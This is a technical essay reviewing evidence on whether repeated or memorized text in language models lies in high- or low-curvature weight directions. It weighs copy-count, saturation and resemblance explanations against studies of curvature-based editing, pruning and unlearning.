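There is good evidence that saturation happens in image classifiers. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images with full-batch gradient descent and tracked its sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. With a squared loss, sharpness kept rising apart from a brief early dip. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, it dropped at the end of training. They then examined the two factors in the formula above separately. The margins of ten sample images all rose and their $p(1-p)$ values all fell, while the part from $J$ kept growing. The fall in $p(1-p)$ outweighed the growth from $J$, but a calculation that holds $J$ fixed would overstate saturation.

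Those networks saw the same images many times and could become certain of nearly all of them. Language models are much less certain of most text, so token-level measurements are more relevant. The nearest thing to such a measurement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs according to a reward. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that the size of a single token's gradient with respect to any layer's activations lies between two multiples of $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is now the probability that the model gave the token. They also measured the gradient norm over all parameters in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solving logic puzzles, and found that it was roughly proportional to $1-\pi$.

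Their tokens were sampled from the model, as the Fisher matrix requires. For a two-way prediction, squaring a gradient proportional to $1-\pi$ and averaging over the samples gives a value proportional to $p(1-p)$. Their result therefore comes close to directly confirming the factor in a large language model. However, the texts were fresh reasoning rather than memorized passages, and the team compared only four broad probability groups. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, with tokens below 0.2 probability producing a gradient about eight times as large as tokens above 0.8.

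The evidence on memorized text itself conflicts. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) compared paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M recites with paragraphs that it does not. The memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, though a larger share of their gradient fell in the lower layers. Saturation predicts smaller gradients, and the paper gives the same explanation, that the model assigns lower probability to the other paragraphs.

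Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found nearly the reverse in the Pythia models. They compared memorized sequences that had more than five copies, memorized sequences that had at most five, and two control groups that the model doesn't recite. On average, the loss on the heavily repeated sequences was the most sensitive to changes in the weights. From early in training, updates from other data also kept making the model partly forget these sequences, so it needed further copies to restore them. Those updates had almost no such effect on the rarer memorized sequences.

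If this is right, the rest of the corpus acts like strong weight decay that applies only to repeated text. It would keep $p$ below the level repetition alone would produce, and that text would never become as flat as it does in the toy model.

The repeated sequences also combined the highest sensitivity with the smallest simulated training updates, which supports the same conclusion. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the recent size of gradients at that weight, so a large gradient that yields a small update is probably concentrated in weights where other text also produces large gradients. Eichin and colleagues average the gradient over the whole step, so a gradient that grew during the step could also explain the result, but that growth would itself indicate high curvature.

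Neither study is conclusive. Stoehr and colleagues did not compare gradients across copy counts, and they chose comparison paragraphs that the model predicts badly. Eichin and colleagues grouped sequences by copy count, but they used only 32 sequences per group and simulated the updates. Both studies also computed gradients on the text's actual next tokens, so the squared gradient scales with $(1-p)^2$, which at $p$ = 0.99 is about a hundred times smaller than $p(1-p)$. Still, the Pythia result is more relevant, and it makes a simple version of the second view hard to defend.

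### Copies raise A more than G

Saturation limits a passage's contribution to the gradient matrix $G$ in K-FAC, but not to the activation matrix $A$. Like the Fisher matrix, $G$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which $A$ lacks. A passage produces activations of about the same size whether or not the model can predict what follows, so its contribution to $A$ grows in proportion to its number of copies. In the toy model, increasing the copies from 10,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the text's contribution to $A$ by 100 and its contribution to $G$ by only about 2.

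A heavily repeated text should therefore have prominent input directions and weak output-gradient directions. This breaks K-FAC's main assumption, which *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) describes as approximate independence between activations and backpropagated errors. Saturation violates independence systematically, because inputs from well-learned text come with unusually small gradients. For a related measure at a model's output layer, the paper derives a correction factor that equals 1 when independence holds.

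Suppose a text makes up 1% of the data, only this text uses a certain input direction, and the model predicts it with $p$ = 0.999. The text shares an output direction with all other text, for which the average squared gradient is 0.1. The true averaged curvature along the component that joins the two directions is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. K-FAC multiplies the 0.01 from $A$ by the overall average from $G$, which is about 0.099, and gets 0.00099, about a hundred times too high.

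The first view's argument that K-FAC penalizes repeated text assumed that no other text shares its output direction. When many texts share that direction, the error can go the other way, and K-FAC may rank a saturated text almost as high as if it had never saturated. The curvature edit could then keep boilerplate that an exact Fisher matrix would rank near the bottom. Merullo and colleagues' comparison of activations on memorized and ordinary text covers only input directions, so it would not reveal this error.

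EK-FAC corrects much of the problem. It keeps K-FAC's components but replaces each score with the measured average squared gradient along that component. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared several approximations in networks of different depths, widths and training lengths. Going from EK-FAC to K-FAC usually added more error than any other step, accounting for 41% to 60% of the total when training length varied. This error came mainly from K-FAC's wrongly scaled eigenvalues, which are the scores that EK-FAC replaces.

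Even EK-FAC has a sampling problem with text the model predicts confidently. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), researchers usually draw only one label per input. When the model gives a token probability $p$ = 0.99, that draw misses the rival token 99 times in 100, even though the rival supplies nearly all the curvature. For a passage of 50 such tokens, there is about a 60% chance that no draw returns a rival, and the passage then looks almost flat in that sample, whatever its true curvature.

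### A rival explanation of flatness

Saturation is another possible reason why memorized text looks flat. Dilution flattens a text only in the average, but a saturated text is flat on its own because the model is nearly certain of it. Under both explanations, a text that occurs once sits near the bottom of the averaged spectrum, so the spectrum alone can separate them only for repeated text. Per-example curvature scores could also help tell them apart.

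A shared direction that 1% of varied text uses, and where the model remains at even odds, has an averaged curvature of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. If each copy adds the same curvature, the repeated text in the toy model reaches that value at 10,000 copies. With saturation it never does, because even a dataset made up entirely of copies gives only 0.00072. The curvature edit would then remove a software license however often it occurs, whereas under the first view enough copies would protect it.

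This also suggests a different reason why general-purpose directions have high curvature. Many texts share these directions, but the model's predictions on ordinary prose also stay uncertain, because most sentences could continue in several ways. High averaged curvature would then mark directions that many *uncertain* predictions depend on.

Work on continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones, shows that saturation can make important weights look unimportant. Elastic weight consolidation, a common method, uses the Fisher matrix to decide which weights to protect. Liu and Chang (2026) show in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* that when a classifier is correct and confident, the estimated importance of its output weights almost vanishes. They reverse the sign of the classifier's scores before computing importance,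 so that confident predictions produce large gradients, and the modified method outperforms the original. Their image datasets contain hundreds of examples per class, so dilution is unlikely to be the main cause. They also use the true labels to compute importance, which exaggerates the effect compared with a proper Fisher matrix.

### Tokens that stay uncertain

One objection to the second view is that a model can memorize text without being certain of it. Merullo and colleagues label a web passage as memorized if the correct token ranks first at each of 48 positions, and a token can rank first with a probability of 0.4. Heavy repetition doesn't guarantee certainty either. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* shows sequences with thousands of copies that a 6-billion-parameter model still fails to reproduce exactly, often because its output differs in unimportant characters.

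A few uncertain tokens can dominate a passage's curvature. Suppose a passage has 49 tokens at $p$ = 0.999 and one at $p$ = 0.6. The 49 confident tokens contribute about 0.05 in total, and the uncertain one contributes 0.24. If the uncertain token stays uncertain, the passage's curvature keeps growing in proportion to the number of copies. The rate is about 1/43 of what it would be with every token at even odds, so saturation lowers $k$ here, but the growth stays linear. How much this supports the first view depends on where the remaining curvature lies, because an uncertain token may rely on directions that ordinary prose also uses, while the directions that store the recitation stay flat.

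Near-duplicates contain tokens that the model can't learn to predict with certainty. In a set of contracts that differ only in the client's name, the model can learn to predict the template with certainty, but not the name. Curvature per copy then falls for the template but not for the name, which narrows the gap the first view predicts between them.

Facts should behave similarly. Each mention of a common fact adds little curvature because the model already predicts it confidently, while each mention of a rare fact, which the model predicts less confidently, adds almost its full amount. Common facts still have higher averaged curvature in the toy model, because averaged curvature always rises with $m$, but the gap is smaller than it would be if every mention added its full amount.

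### Removing a component is a large change

Curvature describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, whereas the curvature edit sets whole components to zero. In the toy model, deleting the weight returns the prediction to even odds and raises the text's loss to 0.69. Estimating the rise in loss from the slope and curvature at the minimum is nearly exact at 100 copies, where the loss rises by 0.18. At 10,000 copies, the estimate is 0.30, but the loss rises by 0.66. At a million copies, the estimate is 0.024, and the actual rise of 0.69 is almost 30 times the estimate.

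The local estimate is therefore worst for the text the model has learned best. Near the minimum, when the margin is wide, small disturbances barely change the loss, but deleting the component removes the margin altogether. A saturated text can be flat by every local measure and still disappear after the edit, so its disappearance doesn't prove that it was sharp on its own.

Bernstein and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their own experiments, in which they choose directions by a local measure and then change the weights by a large amount. They suggest that large networks may have many directions along which even big changes barely affect the output, but leave the question open. The one-weight model has no such directions, so it probably overestimates the damage.

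## Third view: resemblance to ordinary text matters more than the copy count

Under the first two views, a repeated text has some weight directions of its own, and the views differ on how much curvature builds up there. But most repeated text is fairly ordinary prose, which a language model already has many mechanisms for predicting. According to the third view, the model memorizes such text largely by adjusting these shared mechanisms, so the text's place in the curvature spectrum depends more on what it resembles than on how often it occurs.

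The main support comes from *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which found that repeated natural text is harder to remove from a network than repeated random tokens. The paper concludes that the same components support both memory for natural text and general language ability, and calls this mechanistic entanglement. It studied neurons and never measured curvature, so any claim about the spectrum is an inference from its results.

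### Stories against random tokens

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 344-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories. Each of two runs included 100 stories that occurred 128 times each and 20,000 that occurred once, for a total of about 16 million tokens. In one of the runs, the repeated stories had a canary of random tokens attached.

The team then tried to erase the repeated text by switching off neurons in the MLP layers, which they chose by either pruning or integrated gradients. Pruning trains a sparse mask over the neurons. Integrated gradients estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction by summing gradients as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. With each method, the team switched off a chosen fraction of neurons in every layer and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated text, which was the goal, and on unseen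 stories, which counted as damage.

Neither method worked cleanly on either kind of text, but both did more damage when erasing the repeated stories than when erasing the canaries. The contrast was sharpest for integrated gradients, which removed the canaries very effectively but was less effective on the stories. The copy counts were equal, so they can't explain the difference.

Part of the difference may come from how forgetting is measured. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so erasing a memorized random string can raise the loss on it by nearly that much. The model might have a loss of only 2 on a simple story it has never seen, so perfectly erasing a memorized story would raise the loss on it by at most about 2. The greater damage to unseen stories is harder to explain this way, but those stories come from the same narrow distribution as the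 repeated ones, so "general ability" here means the ability to predict simple stories.

### The minimum-norm theorem

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for entanglement, using a two-layer linear network with a squared loss. Each input has a semantic part, made of features that texts can share, and a private part. The private part of the memorized text is orthogonal to that of every other text, so the network could store the memory there without affecting anything else.

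Let $W^*$ be the smallest weight matrix that fits the other texts, where size means the sum of squared weights, and let $D$ be the length of the change in output that memorization requires. The disentangled solution writes the whole change onto the private part, which adds $D^2$ to the squared size. The entangled solution spreads the change over the $q$ directions that $W^*$ already uses plus one new direction, with at most $D/(q+1)$ on each. If $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the existing directions, this adds at most

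$$\frac{2D}{q+1}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sigma_i + \frac{D^2}{q+1} .$$

The proof assumes that $D$ is greater than 1, $q$ is greater than 2 and every $\sigma_i$ is below $1/(2q)$. With $D$ = 2 and $q$ = 9, the entangled solution adds less than 0.6 and the disentangled one adds 4, because many small changes have a smaller sum of squares than one large change. An earlier result shows that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ends at the smallest solution that fits the data if it starts from a suitable point. It therefore doesn't converge to the disentangled solution.

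The proof also assumes that an entangled solution of this form exists, and the argument depends heavily on that assumption. If the network fits all the other texts exactly, memorizing one more text must leave their outputs unchanged. The change can then act only on $e$, the part of the new input that lies outside the span of the other inputs. The smallest change that fits the new text lies along $e$ and adds $D^2/\lVert e\rVert^2$ to the squared size.

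Suppose the memorized text has the input (1, 2, 1), with the private part last, and the only other training text has the input (1, 0, 0). Then $e$ = (0, 2, 1), and four fifths of the squared change falls on a semantic feature. The theorem's conclusion holds here, since training doesn't rely on the private part alone. But the other text doesn't activate that semantic feature, so the curvature along $e$, averaged over the other training inputs, is zero. Deleting the memory could harm unseen text, but it wouldn't harm the other training text. Entanglement in the theorem's sense therefore doesn't imply high curvature.

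Crowding is probably a better argument for entanglement than small norms. The first matrix of each MLP layer in the TinyStories model has 1,024 inputs, while the training data contain about 16 million tokens. Other text is likely to use every input direction to some extent, so a memorized story has to share directions with it. Curvature depends on how heavily other text uses the directions the story shares.

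### Forgetting and relearning between copies

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a single repeated story that appeared every 40 steps. Its loss fell at each appearance and rose again in between, and these swings were still large late in training. A second theorem in the paper describes the rise in a simplified network, where the score of the memorized next token falls by at least an amount proportional to the number of intervening steps times the smallest similarity between the memorized text's activations and those of the other texts. In ordinary training, this forgetting happens throughout the network. Training on each new copy restores the memory wherever possible, so the memory ends up spread across neurons that all text uses.

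The interference varies by direction, though. Suppose other text removes 10% of the remaining memory per step along a busy direction and 0.1% along a quiet one. After 40 steps, 1.5% of the memory is left along the busy direction and 96% along the quiet one. The memory from repeated copies therefore accumulates mainly in the quiet direction.

A short derivation, which is not in the paper, shows where this process ends for a linear layer with squared loss and weight decay $c$. Let $A$ be the K-FAC activation matrix for the $N$ other texts, and add $m$ copies of a text with input $a$ and target $t$. If $W$ and $W'$ are the best weights without and with the copies,

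$$W' - W = \frac{m}{N}\,(t - W'a)\,a^\top (A + cI)^{-1} .$$

The number of copies, $m$, affects the size of the change but not its input direction. The inverse matrix shrinks the change along input directions that other text uses heavily. Suppose $c$ is negligible and $a$ has equal components along two directions, where the average squared activation of other text is 1 and 0.01. The stored change is then 100 times larger along the second direction than along the first. The average curvature from other text is 0.505 along $a$, but only 0.0101 along the stored change.

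A network can thus process a natural text through busy, high-curvature directions while storing the text's exact wording in low-curvature ones. Real training stops before this minimum, so recent copies also leave traces in the high-curvature directions. This agrees with Eichin and colleagues' finding that other data keep overwriting heavily repeated passages.

### Neurons set aside for memorization

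If interference spreads a memory through the network, shielding some neurons from interference should concentrate the memory in those neurons. Ghosal and colleagues first tried a cruder approach, in which repeated text updated only designated memorization neurons and all other text updated only the rest. The resulting model predicted unseen stories worse than a normal one, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

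Their method, MemSinks, lets every text update the shared neurons, which make up 70% of each MLP layer in the TinyStories model. The remaining 30% form a pool, and each text's identifier determines which of them are active. All copies of a text activate the same pool neurons, each of which stays inactive for most other texts. After training, the team deletes the whole pool. In the TinyStories model, this raised the loss on the repeated stories to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorized them, and the loss on unseen stories was close to that of normal training.

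The team then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens. Most of the data came from SlimPajama, and the rest was 5,000 repeated TinyStories documents. After normal training, the loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on unseen ones. With the new method, deleting the pool closed at least half of this gap. The network then did as well as or better on unseen stories than a model trained on deduplicated data, so it still benefited from the repetition.

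This result limits the third view. The text and the copy count were the same as in normal training, but much of the memory was stored elsewhere. A memory of text that resembles ordinary text therefore doesn't have to be stored in shared components, and entanglement results at least partly from current training methods.

### What the claim would imply for curvature

If the third view is right, repeated natural text should lie partly in high-curvature directions, because other text keeps the curvature high there. Canaries should stay in low-curvature directions at any feasible copy count. This is an inference that Ghosal and colleagues don't make.

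In the earlier example of a million texts, a shared direction has an average curvature of 0.01 and each copy of a repeated text has a curvature of 100. Suppose that 60% of a natural text's squared gradient lies along the shared direction, and none of a canary's does. The average curvature along each text's own gradient is then

$$0.006 + 0.0001\,m \quad\text{(natural)}, \qquad 0.0001\,m \quad\text{(canary)} .$$

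Resemblance adds a fixed amount to the natural text's curvature, equal to what 60 copies would add. With one copy each, the natural text's curvature is 61 times the canary's. With 1,000 copies each, the curvature is 0.106 for the natural text and 0.1 for the canary, so resemblance hardly matters. The first and third views are therefore compatible, and a text's share of the data determines whether copy count or resemblance has the larger effect. In SlimPajama, which has roughly 6.3 billion 100-token passages, resemblance would add as much as 378,000 copies, far more than nearly any web passage has. Saturation would strengthen the third view, because it reduces what each copy adds but not what resemblance adds. The amount resemblance adds depends on the gradient's direction, not its length.

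The TinyStories experiment is at the other extreme, with repeated items making up 12,800 of its 32,800 training sequences, or 39%. Each item makes up one sequence in 256, which in a set of a million texts would be about 3,900 copies, or 65 times the head start. If copies add up at the assumed rate, these items should have high curvature too. So even if we measured curvature directly in these models, we might learn little about text on the web, where each passage has a tiny share.

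In this view, as in the first, a contract's template ranks above the client's name. Here that holds even for a contract that occurs once, because other legal and formal writing resembles the template. Similarly, the grammar and most of the words in a sentence that states a rare fact rely on shared directions, and only the fact itself requires separate ones.

### Does recall depend on general language ability?

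Recent evidence on entanglement is mixed. Some of the strongest evidence against it comes from *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, in which Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. They trained on/off gates to find heads they could remove without worsening a model's predictions on WikiText, a standard language benchmark. In GPT-2 XL, they removed 729 of 1,200 heads. The number of memorized passages the model could continue exactly for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to 146.82. Across three models and two benchmarks, recitation of memorized passages fell by 44% to 94%.

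If recall were inseparable from language ability, this result should not be possible. But the network may still remember most of each passage, because a single wrong token breaks exact recitation. If each token independently has a 93% chance of surviving the edit, only about 10% of 32-token passages survive in full. The researchers also chose the heads using the benchmark on which they report the improvement, though with separate data, so damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed. The two benchmarks led to different sets of removable heads, and removing either set suppressed recitation. Memory therefore seems to be spread widely over the heads, which is compatible with a weak form of entanglement.

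Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation in the Pythia models by setting a tiny fraction of the internal weights to zero, which barely raised the loss on other text. In models of up to one billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head was enough. Since one head can't hold the wording of many unrelated passages, it more likely belongs to a recall mechanism that these passages share. The third view doesn't account for such a mechanism, which could have fairly high curvature, because the model uses it for many texts, without being part of general language ability.

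They also argue that memorized passages with few copies occupy a part of weight space orthogonal to the influence of other data, because the average alignment between the two is close to zero. That would be evidence against the third view, since natural text should share directions with other text even when it is rare. But the control passages, which the model doesn't recite, show the same near-zero alignment, even though ordinary text surely shares directions with other text. Unlike curvature, alignments can cancel when averaged, so these results don't show how much curvature the passages share.

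*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for entanglement in small transformers trained on four-digit addition with wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. The models learned the wrong answers almost perfectly, but they still computed the right ones internally on those same problems. A prediction read out at an intermediate layer was the correct first digit about half the time and the memorized wrong digit about 10% of the time. By the final layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. In a second task, which required combining two facts about people, erasing the intermediate person from the model's activations also damaged its memory for wrong answers, even though memorizing them did not logically require that person.

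So arbitrary content can also depend on general mechanisms, which complicates the contrast between natural text and canaries. This is probably because only the answers in these tasks were arbitrary, while the questions looked ordinary. In K-FAC's terms, the input directions were ordinary and only the output was unusual, whereas a string of random tokens is unusual in both. Resemblance to ordinary text may therefore matter mainly for the context that triggers a memory, and less for the content.

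*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024), an older paper, makes the most direct comparison of natural and scrambled text at equal copy counts. Huang, Yang and Potts continued training Pythia models with 100 new passages inserted at fixed intervals, and did the same with versions whose tokens they had shuffled. The models generally memorized longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones, though one checkpoint was an exception. Later checkpoints, which are better language models, memorized more of both kinds. A control model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about 25% of the memorized tokens.

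For the other 75%, Huang and colleagues copied internal activations from the model that had memorized the passages into the control model. When this produced the next memorized token, most of the control model's layers could do the same work with their own weights more than half the time. A few lower layers could do so only about 30% of the time, so they probably store information specific to the passages. Recall in this experiment seems to use a modest amount of dedicated storage that relies on a lot of general computation. The model had only 160 million parameters, and larger models may have more room to keep storage and general computation separate.

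Fine-tuning experiments at OpenAI also suggest that the copy count isn't enough to predict memory. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that a model can repeatedly copy a secret from its input and still fail to recall it when the input no longer contains it. Recall can become reliable when training requires the model to predict the secret from its context. This supports the third view's claim that repetition alone doesn't decide the outcome, but the deciding factor here was the training task rather than resemblance to ordinary text.

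### Hard to remove doesn't mean high curvature

The step from neurons to curvature is the weakest part of the argument, because each direction in the curvature spectrum usually involves many neurons. The MLP layers in the TinyStories model have 4,096 neurons each. If a memory lies along one low-curvature direction spread evenly over all of them, switching off 10% of the neurons removes only 10% of its squared length and also damages every other direction that passes through those neurons. Erasing this memory neuron by neuron would do a lot of damage, although deleting its one direction might be harmless. The canaries may have been easier to remove simply because they occupied fewer neurons.

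Merullo and colleagues came closest to testing this view directly, by comparing how strongly memorized and ordinary text activate different parts of the spectrum. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of an OLMo 7B model, memorized text produced 23.1% stronger activation than ordinary text in the bottom half of the spectrum, while ordinary text produced 26% stronger activation in the top 10%. Memorized text therefore activated the top directions at about 79% of the strength of ordinary text. This supports a moderate version of the third view, in which memorized natural text uses high-curvature directions heavily but relies on low-curvature ones more than ordinary text does. The comparison didn't include canaries or separate the results by copy count, so it can't show whether resemblance is the cause.

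It also measures only which directions a text passes through. The derivation for a linear layer suggests that the memory can lie at much lower curvature than the activations do. The curvature edit suppresses recitation, which shows that something essential to recall does lie at low curvature. If so, the third view is mostly right about which parts of the network a familiar passage uses, but mostly wrong about where the network stores the exact wording.

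## What removing low-curvature weights does to repeated passages and to facts

Most of the evidence that recall depends on low-curvature components comes from the curvature edit, in which Merullo and colleagues keep the highest-scoring components of a few MLP matrices and delete the rest. If repeating a text shifts its storage toward higher-curvature components, the model should still recall heavily repeated passages more often than other passages after this edit. The experiments had a different purpose, but they are the closest published test of that prediction.

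### Recall of memorized passages

The team used two sets of memorized text. The first is 1,000 passages from Dolma, the mostly web-based corpus behind the OLMo models. The team used half of them to choose the edit's settings and the other half to test it. The model reads 64 tokens of a passage and must produce the next 48. The second is the set of 512 historical quotations, which the team did not use to choose the settings and which require only eight tokens from the model. In both sets, a single wrong token counts as a failure.

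| Model and edit | Dolma passages recalled | Quotations recalled | Perplexity on other text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, singular-value truncation | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
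| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

The table includes two other edits for comparison. Singular-value truncation keeps the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most, and uses no data. BalancedSubnet is an unlearning method that switches off individual weights, chosen to raise the loss on the passages to be forgotten while keeping it low on other text.

On the Dolma passages, singular-value truncation worked as well as the curvature edit, at slightly lower perplexity in the 7B model. These recall results therefore don't show that curvature is the property that matters. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two orderings may partly coincide, because a matrix may be most sensitive along the input directions that its data use most, but they didn't test this directly.

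The paper reports no copy counts, so readers can only guess from a passage's content how often it occurs. The ten Dolma samples printed for the 7B model are largely boilerplate and scripture, which tend to have many copies. The edit changed the model's output for nearly all of them. A "save for later" notice became a different notice about saving an item, and a university's postal address became a request for a grant number. A verse from Matthew about a wedding lost its King James wording and came out much like modern translations. Another verse, about a pearl of great price, stayed the same to the end of the printed sample.

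This is evidence against a strong version of the first view, in which any substantial repetition protects a text, but not against the copy-count formula itself. By the earlier estimate, a passage in a web-sized corpus might need hundreds of thousands of copies to rival a direction that 1% of all text uses, and a typical cookie notice or Bible verse probably has far fewer. All three views therefore predict that most boilerplate is removable.

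A recall rate of 3.4% means that the edited model still recalled about 17 of the 500 test passages intact. If these were the passages with the most copies, they would give the first view some support, but the paper doesn't identify them. Goodfire acknowledges in its explainer that some memorized examples may survive the edit.

### Why more quotations survived

In the 7B model, quotations survived the curvature edit almost five times as often as Dolma passages. But the quotations had to survive for only eight tokens, compared with 48 for the Dolma passages, so the difference doesn't establish that repetition has moved famous quotations, which appear in many places, to higher curvature.

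Suppose that every token survives the edit independently and with the same probability. The recall rates then imply per-token survival of

$$0.161^{1/8} \approx 0.80 \quad\text{(quotations)}, \qquad 0.034^{1/48} \approx 0.93 \quad\text{(Dolma)} .$$

By this measure the edit did more damage to the quotations. If the team had scored the Dolma passages on their first eight tokens, about 57% would have passed. The 1B model gives a similar picture, with 0.85 for quotations and 0.93 for Dolma. (One passage in the paper swaps the lengths of the prompt and the continuation. If the Dolma continuations really had 64 tokens, the 7B figure would be 0.95.)

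The paper also reports edit distance, the number of token edits needed to turn the model's output into the original, divided by the original's length. The average was 0.704 for Dolma passages (about 34 edits in 48 tokens) and 0.625 for quotations (about five in eight). The quotations did slightly better on this measure, so the two ways of correcting for length give different answers about which set suffered more. The gap between the sets is also far smaller in edit distance than in raw recall rate.

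Treating token errors as independent is crude. If each Dolma token independently had a 93% chance of being correct, the average edit distance would be about 0.07, a tenth of the actual value. The model continues from its own output, so one wrong token changes the context for everything after it. It might be better to assume that the risk of a first error is the same at every token and that everything after that error is wrong. The same per-token rates then imply distances of about 0.72 for Dolma and 0.59 for quotations, close to the measured values.

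Even this version doesn't fit the results of a robustness test on the long passages. The edited model's exact matches averaged 6.6 tokens in that test, but a constant per-token risk that lets 3.4% of passages through would give an average of about 13. The passages must therefore differ a lot, with many diverging from the original text almost at once and a few matching it to the end. A constant risk fitted to the 6.6-token average would let about a third of the Dolma passages through their first eight tokens, which is still twice the rate for quotations. None of these estimates replaces scoring both sets on the same number of tokens.

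BalancedSubnet shows how misleading the calculation can be. Its edit distance was only 0.180 for quotations but 0.860 for Dolma passages, yet its recall rates of 60% and 6% both imply per-token survival of about 0.94. On most of the printed Dolma samples, its output is the word "measure" repeated, probably because it had trained on passages from the same set.

The two sets also differ in ways that correcting for length can't fix. A Dolma passage comes with a 64-token prompt, whereas a short quotation may have only a token or two before the part to complete. The last words of a well-known sentence may also be easier to guess than the middle of a web page. The team chose which layers to edit, and how strongly, by testing on Dolma passages, so the settings may work best on those passages. Singular-value truncation produces a similar gap between the two sets, although it doesn't use curvature.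 The gap is therefore weak evidence that famous text occupies a distinct part of the curvature spectrum.

The paper also prints outputs for some familiar openings, though the model may not have memorized all of them. After the edit, the 7B model still continues the preamble of the US Constitution correctly, at least for the 50 characters shown. It loses the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, repeating "toil and trouble" instead of continuing to the line about the fire and the cauldron. It completes the sentence about the quick brown fox but loses the standard description of "Lorem Ipsum" placeholder text, which must appear on a huge number of websites. The opening of the first Harry Potter novel survives except for a stray "London" after "Privet Drive". These examples are anecdotal, but they don't suggest that fame or repetition alone determines which passages survive.

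### Survival and margins

Even if repeated text survived more often in a fair comparison, there would be two possible explanations. The edit might have kept the components that store the text, or it might have damaged them and still left the memorized token the most likely. The second requires only that the memorized token score far enough above the alternatives.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured these margins as the gap between the two highest token scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The gap averaged 8.79 on memorized sequences in Pythia-2.8B and 7.68 in GPT-2 XL, compared with about 2 on other sequences from the training data. A gap of 8 makes the favored token about 3,000 times as likely as the runner-up.

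A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an edit shifts the margin at every token by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 4. One text has a margin of 8 at every token and another has a margin of 4. Both are stored at the same place in the curvature spectrum and suffer the same damage. A single token keeps its lead with probability 98% in the first text and 84% in the second. If tokens survive independently, the results for whole passages are as follows.

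| Margin at each token | Intact after 8 tokens | Intact after 48 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.03% |

In the one-weight model from the second view, repetition raises the margin from 0.4 at 100 copies to 7.2 at a million. If real networks behave at all like this, survival will rise with the number of copies even when the text stays at the bottom of the spectrum. A plot of survival against copy count therefore wouldn't show whether repetition moves text to higher curvature.

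A model can also lose the ability to recite a passage after an edit that didn't target memory at all. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro pruned GPT-2 XL, the model could still recite 473 passages after they removed carefully chosen attention heads, but only 330 after they removed heads at random. This is an extreme case, because random removal also ruined the model's general predictions.

Wang and Bagci (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways and tracked 16 short-answer tasks. Four kinds of damage were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers, and three were standard compression methods. Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order under any two kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of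 0.90. The order under compression matched the order under random damage almost as closely, with a correlation of 0.875.

In every model, tasks failed earlier when the intact model had a small margin between the right answer and the best wrong one. Margins explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks and usually predicted the order of failure better than the intact model's accuracy did. Wang and Bagci estimate that a task's fragility falls roughly with the square of its margin. They also found that a task is more fragile when the model must write out an answer exactly than when it chooses from a list. Reciting 48 tokens without an error is an extreme case of writing out an answer exactly, so almost any damage should make it fail early.

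Merullo and colleagues found that after the curvature edit, the 7B model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions with the answer in a supplied text, 74% to 86% on questions it must answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. They interpret this order as a spectrum from general mechanisms to specialized ones. But arithmetic is also fragile under random damage, which makes the order harder to interpret. In every case Wang and Bagci tested, each extra number in a sum made the task fail sooner.

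Arithmetic is also hard to explain under the first view. Simple sums must occur very often in web text, but the edit harms them more than it harms most factual questions. In one printed example, the edited model reproduces the original reasoning about three flocks of sheep word for word, then adds 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Frequency alone didn't protect the sum, but the same sum can appear in many different contexts, which may limit how much curvature accumulates along any one direction.

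Margins probably don't explain everything. The team also measured activations without deleting any weights. In the edited layers, memorized text activates the low-curvature half of the spectrum about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA, a science test that the edit barely affects. Activations from arithmetic and trivia questions resemble those from memorized text more closely than OpenBookQA activations do. This suggests that the fragile tasks use low-curvature directions more, although the directions a text activates need not be the ones that store it.

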